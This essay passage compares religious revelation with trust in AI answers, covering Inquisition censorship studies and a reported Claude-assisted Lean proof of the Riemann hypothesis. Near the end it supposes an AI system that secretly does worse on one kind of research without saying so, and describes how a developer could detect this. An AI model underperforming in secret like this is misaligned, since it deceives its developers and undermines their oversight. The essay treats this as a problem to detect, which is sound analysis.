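Hardly any discovery about nature could count against a mystery like the Trinity. Galileo's judges, by contrast, were defending a traditional reading of verses about the sun, which people could investigate. But some mysteries could conflict with scientific theories. Catholics believe that the bread of communion becomes Christ's body while still looking and tasting like bread, and some theologians opposed the theory that matter consists of atoms because it seemed to make this impossible.

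### Historians who credit the Church

Many historians doubt that science and religion are natural enemies. Qidwai's *History of science, religion and the 'big picture'* challenges both this "conflict thesis" and the story of an Islamic Golden Age followed by decline.

Grant has stressed how much science owed to medieval universities. Popes protected these universities, which taught Aristotle's logic and natural philosophy to arts students. Most theologians studied these subjects before theology. Tempier found 219 theses to ban only because people at a university under his own authority were discussing them.

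The Church continued to support astronomy after Galileo's trial. In 1655, Giovanni Domenico Cassini laid out a line on the floor of the basilica of San Petronio in Bologna, a city the pope ruled, and tracked the sun's image along it through the year. The Church wanted such measurements to calculate the date of Easter correctly. Cassini's measurements also supported Kepler's account of how the sun's apparent speed varies.

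These examples refute the claim that religious authorities always opposed science. They do not show that science did better than it would have under other patrons, since few other institutions in medieval Europe could have paid for universities. A church can also pay for one inquiry while punishing another. Cassini could publish his measurements, but an astronomer in Bologna risked trouble if he taught that the earth really moves.

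### Belief and punishment

The Catholic Church founded the Roman Inquisition in 1542 to prosecute heresy in Italy. Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2023), in *Science under Inquisition*, used biographies of 11,550 notable Europeans born between 1454 and 1618 to estimate how the Inquisition affected which careers people chose and where they lived. They distinguished the fear of punishment from a social stigma against science, since a scientist who moved to Poland could escape an Italian tribunal but not the attitudes he grew up with. They also measured the effect of having fewer scientists to learn from after some had left.

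Dewitte and colleagues found that fear and the loss of teachers both reduced the number of scientists, but stigma had no clear effect. In their model, 13.9% of notable Italians would have been scientists without the Inquisition, compared with 10.6% with it, a fall of about 24%. However, when they added lands under the older Spanish Inquisition, people who grew up near a tribunal were about 20 percentage points less likely to become scientists. Punishment may therefore change attitudes after a few generations.

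One of their examples is Niccolò Buccella, a surgeon from Padua who fled when the Inquisition threatened to arrest him in 1571 and became the Polish king's doctor. Buccella had also been an Anabaptist, a member of a radical Protestant movement. The inquisitors may therefore have cared more about his religion than his surgery, but Padua still lost a teacher of anatomy when he left.

Censorship could also change what scholars chose to study. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. The median published scholar active in 1470–1539 had 93 publications, counting later editions, while the median in 1680–1749 had 27. Across Europe the median hardly changed. They estimate that the average logarithm of a scholar's publications would have been 43%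 higher without censorship, and they attribute half of the effect to scholars moving into safer subjects. Censors produced this effect by banning only about 18% of nonconformist books.

Both estimates depend on models of how people would have behaved in a hypothetical Italy. Tarrant's *Censoring Science in Sixteenth-Century Italy* adds that historians have had trouble measuring the effects of Church censorship because few could see the Inquisition's archives until relatively recently. But both the estimates and Galileo's case suggest that a tribunal affects many more people than it tries.

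The effect of belief alone is harder to measure. Chaney found that the share of authors whose biographers called them unusually religious fell from about 4% in the 800s to under 1% in the 1400s. This counts against the idea that science declined because everyone became more devout, though biographers' remarks are a rough guide to a whole society.

Marginal Revolution's *Science and religious dogmatism* (2024) quotes a study by the economist Matías Cabello, which found that, within the same city and period, scientists who doubted God and the scriptures were considerably more productive than those with dogmatic beliefs. People in the same city lived under the same laws, so differences in punishment would not easily explain the gap. But Why Evolution Is True's *How religion impedes science* (2024) objects that the data show only a correlation. Some scientists may have begun to doubt because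 of what they discovered, and biographers may be more likely to record the doubts of famous people.

Individual cases show that belief in revelation can coexist with scientific inquiry, and that punishment for dissent does not require such belief. Isaac Newton accepted the Bible as revelation, studied its prophecies for decades, and still worked out the laws of motion. He did have to hide his rejection of the Trinity, because he could have lost his post at Cambridge over it. In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics without appealing to any revelation.

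Revelation can still give people a special motive to punish. Aquinas argued that because rulers execute forgers, who corrupt money, they may justly execute heretics, who corrupt the faith that gives life to the soul. Someone who thinks a false doctrine will deprive people of eternal happiness has a stronger reason to silence it than a chemist has to silence a rival. But believers do not have to draw Aquinas's conclusion. In 1965, bishops who held the same creed as Galileo's judges declared that nobody may force another person's conscience in religion.

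## How far does the comparison with answers from AI hold?

Computers now give some answers that people could not have worked out and cannot follow. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the most famous open problem in their subject, although no human had read all of it. One of them had found it with Claude, an artificial intelligence (AI) system made by Anthropic. Several writers have described AI systems as oracles, and some people talk about them as if they were gods.

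### Oracles, idols and algorithms

Researchers have used the word "oracle" in a non-religious sense for systems that answer questions. In 1939, the British mathematician Alan Turing used it for an imaginary device that answers questions no computer could settle, and said that it "cannot be a machine". In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used "Oracle AI" for a very intelligent system that only answers questions. They thought it might be safer than a system that could act, but still dangerous.

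In a 2020 article, the anthropologist Beth Singler examined Twitter posts by people who called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", for example because a website had shown their work to a large audience. She took the phrase as a sign that people were thinking about AI in an implicitly religious way. But thanking an algorithm for good luck is more like thanking fate than accepting a doctrine, because there is no claim to accept.

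The Catholic Church has warned against treating AI as divine. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, begins from the belief that intelligence is a gift and an essential part of how God made people in his image. A passage reprinted in Inside the Vatican's *Vatican on AI* (2025) calls AI "a creation of human hands" and says that people must never ascribe undue worth to it. It quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man who makes an idol is better than the thing he worships because he has life and the idol never did.

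This argument is about worth, not accuracy. A woman is worth more than her calculator, which is a good reason not to worship it. But she has no reason to doubt its answers, because it is still better than she is at multiplication.

A year later, in his message for the Church's communications day, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), Pope Leo XIV criticised "naively uncritical reliance" on AI as an omniscient friend and "an 'oracle' of all advice". The American bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes the message in *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026). He thought such reliance could weaken people's ability to think analytically and to understand what things mean. Like Kant's complaint about guardians, his criticism would apply even if the advice were always right. It applies less to someone who asks an AI system to explain a proof than to someone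 who asks only for the answer. In May 2026, the pope devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

Philosophers have asked whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority, as a doctor can. In "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025), Rico Hauswald considers the objection that authorities hold beliefs and intend to share them, which AI systems may not do. It is not clear why this should matter to someone who only wants the right answer. A thermometer has no beliefs, but a nurse sensibly trusts it over her own hand on a patient's forehead. However, Zagzebski based trust in other people partly on the fact that they have the same faculties as we do. This reason does not obviously extend to a machine, so people would have to rely much more on its track record.

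### The Riemann hypothesis

The problem Claude helped to solve is the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A whole number near *n* has a chance of roughly 1/ln *n* of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so adding up 1/ln *n* for every whole number from 2 to *x* estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. For one trillion, the estimate is about 37,607,950,000, which is about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, and that for one trillion it is less than about 1.1 million.

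Mathematicians had tested the hypothesis by computer many times, and it had always passed. They did not count this as proof, because patterns in the primes can hold for a huge range of numbers and then fail. For example, the estimate above is too high in every case anyone has worked out, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first exception probably has more than 300 digits.

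On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge had guided the search, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics.

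Alpöge did not publish a paper explaining the proof. He first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

### What the computer checked

Checking a proof in Lean takes no insight, even if finding it took a great deal. A Lean proof consists of very small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, the assumptions all its proofs start from.

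A correct proof may still prove something other than what people think. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is 3 or more. A programmer might write this for all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and the statement would then be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it.

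A more common danger is that the code proves something true but less important. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who heard that a paper came with checked code could easily have believed that the computer had checked the main theorem.

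In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) lists four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about such proofs: whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles (meaning that Lean can process all of it), whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave satisfactory answers to all four.

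Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two comparison programs confirmed that it proved exactly this statement. Several checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Using several checkers mattered because Lean once had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through.

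### What people still had to trust

Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. People also had to assume that the computers had not all made the same mistake and that the experts had read the statement correctly. Mathematicians make similar assumptions about most theorems.

Anyone without a powerful computer also had to trust the people who ran the checks. When Buzzard tried to compile an earlier Anthropic proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few people have such a machine, but anyone who does can repeat the checks, whereas the descendants of the Israelites at Sinai could not go back and listen for themselves. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein,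 2026) describes Rubinstein's own run on computers at the University of Waterloo, and he published the scripts he used. He compiled all 175,187 files, and a second, independently written kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error.

Nobody had to trust Claude, however. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis because the proof passed the checks, and they would have accepted the same file from a known liar. Christians, by contrast, accept the mysteries on God's authority. Comparing this proof to a revelation is therefore misleading, even though people did not understand the proof.

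Around the same time, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. A person had written it and other people could read it, but Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### How much of the proof people understand

Three days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, *The Register* published a remark by Buzzard, which McBurnett quotes: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians have since made progress, mostly in understanding how the parts of the argument fit together.

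Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. Each zero that matters corresponds to a wave in the distribution of the primes. If a zero lies on the line mathematicians label 1/2, its wave grows like the square root of *x*. A zero on the line labeled 0.6 would produce a wave that grows faster, like *x* to the power 0.6. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these zeros lie on the 1/2 line.

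*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes the proof in three stages. The first sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes, which is *x* to a power only slightly above 1/2 and holds across long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would push the sum above this limit, so there can be no such zero. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left of the line, since a zero at 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6.

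Mathematicians already understood the kinds of argument used in the second and third stages, so almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. It relies on chains of about √*x* constructions called theta lifts. If *x* were one trillion, a chain would contain about a million theta lifts.

By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper limit of this kind, but reduces the limit to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the whole proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Rubinstein found that six checkers accepted the shorter version. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it leaves the key arithmetic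 bound unproved. So after twelve days, people could explain fairly well why the Riemann hypothesis follows from the limit, but not why the limit holds.

Of the four things a believer may lack, mathematicians mainly lacked an explanation. They knew exactly what the hypothesis meant and could check the proof. They also had a derivation on their computers, though nobody could follow all of it. A believer in the Trinity is in a much weaker position, with no derivation, no way to check the doctrine, and only a partial grasp of its meaning.

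Mathematicians can still use the result, as Aquinas's musician could use a theorem borrowed from arithmetic. In the 1970s, Gary Miller devised a quick test for prime numbers that is always correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge proved the form of the hypothesis that the test needs, so people can now rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

### Answers that no one can check

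Suppose a president asks an AI system whether to go to war. No proof-checking program can verify its answer, so she is in much the same position as Croesus when he asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia. Even a perfect record on questions people can check would not show that the system was reliable on this one. The comparison with revelation is most useful for answers like this, which people can accept only by trusting the source.

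The First Vatican Council dealt with this problem by teaching that God can neither deceive nor be deceived. Some biblical passages are awkward for this teaching, such as 1 Kings 22, where a prophet says that God has put a lying spirit in the mouths of King Ahab's other prophets. Theologians have usually said that God only permitted the lie. But no one can make the council's claim about AI systems. They make mistakes (a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers), and they could mislead people about how well they did their work.

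Suppose an AI system has learned to do worse work on one kind of research without saying so. It completes 20 of every 100 coding tasks when its developer presents them as ordinary work, but only 10 when the developer presents the same tasks as part of that research. People could give the work to someone else if the system refused openly, but they do not know that it is holding back.

Someone who gave the system only one task would probably not notice, because it fails at 80 of every 100 ordinary tasks and a failure would not look strange. But the developer could detect the difference by giving the system many similar tasks and changing only the description. Believers cannot run such an experiment on God, and Deuteronomy 6:16 tells the Israelites not to put him to the test.

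This difference counts in favour of AI, since people can look for dishonesty and may find it. But they can only run such experiments on tasks they know how to grade. If the system would mislead the president about the war, an experiment would reveal this only if the same behaviour appeared in tasks that people can grade. If she let the system's advice replace her own reasons, she would be as exposed as the people Lackey worried about, who defer to predatory experts.

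### The prospect of understanding later

Christians who accept the Trinity hope to see God after death, whereas mathematicians can hope to understand the Riemann proof much sooner and can work toward doing so. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his colleagues should care less about proving results first and more about digesting proofs. In a passage that McBurnett quotes, Tao describes a result eventually being "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

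This does not always happen quickly. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Other mathematicians later shortened the proof, but forty years after the original, every known proof still needed a computer.

Some truths may never have an explanation that people can follow. Logicians have shown that some short statements have only extremely long proofs in a given system. A computer might prove such a statement, but the proof could be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. That would be the closest thing in mathematics to a theological mystery, though the statement itself could be clear. A computer with more memory might also handle the proof, whereas the First Vatican Council taught that the mysteries exceed every created intellect.

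AI systems can also help people understand the answers they produce, as Rubinstein's guide illustrates. Believers who want to know how the Father begets the Son have nobody comparable to ask. However, an AI system's explanation may be wrong even when its proof is right, because Lean checks the proof, not the explanation. A clear but mistaken explanation could make readers think they understand when they don't. Rubinstein's draft reduces this danger by listing what it has not proved.

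### Fixed messages and growing ones

Catholics believe that public revelation ended with the apostles, and Muslims believe that Muhammad was the last prophet, but Latter-day Saints believe that God still gives new revelations to their church's leaders. Answers from AI are more like Latter-day Saint revelation, since AI systems give new answers every day and companies regularly replace the systems.

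A good record is harder to rely on when one model replaces another, because someone who had tested the first and found it honest might trust its successor too much. The text of a fixed scripture doesn't change in this way, though its interpreters can. The rabbis in the story of the oven could refuse to listen to heaven because they already had the law and could study it for themselves. People who depend on a stream of new answers would find it harder to do without their source.

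New answers can also arrive faster than people can examine them. Jews, Christians and Muslims have had many centuries to study their scriptures. About a month after OpenAI released its 722 papers, Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically run the basic tests on many of the Lean proofs. However, a growing body of answers is easier to correct than a fixed scripture. Christians can't withdraw a passage that appears to contain an error the way a mathematician can withdraw a paper with a sign error.

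### What people owe the source

Aquinas thought that people should believe God out of love, and that doing so could earn merit. He also thought that refusing to believe what God has said wrongs God. A mathematician who refused to believe the Riemann proof after seeing the checks would be making a mistake, but she would not be disobeying or insulting Claude.

But she would owe something to other mathematicians. According to a report that Torres summarises, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Claude could use this work because many people had done it and written it down. This agrees with the Vatican's description of AI as a human creation. It is also an important difference from revelation, which believers receive from a mind that did not learn from them.

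It also matters who benefits from people's trust. On Aquinas's view, God needs nothing, so he gains nothing from being believed. But Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when people rely on their systems. Toland suspected priests of introducing mysteries for their own benefit, so he would probably have wanted to know who was selling an AI's answers.
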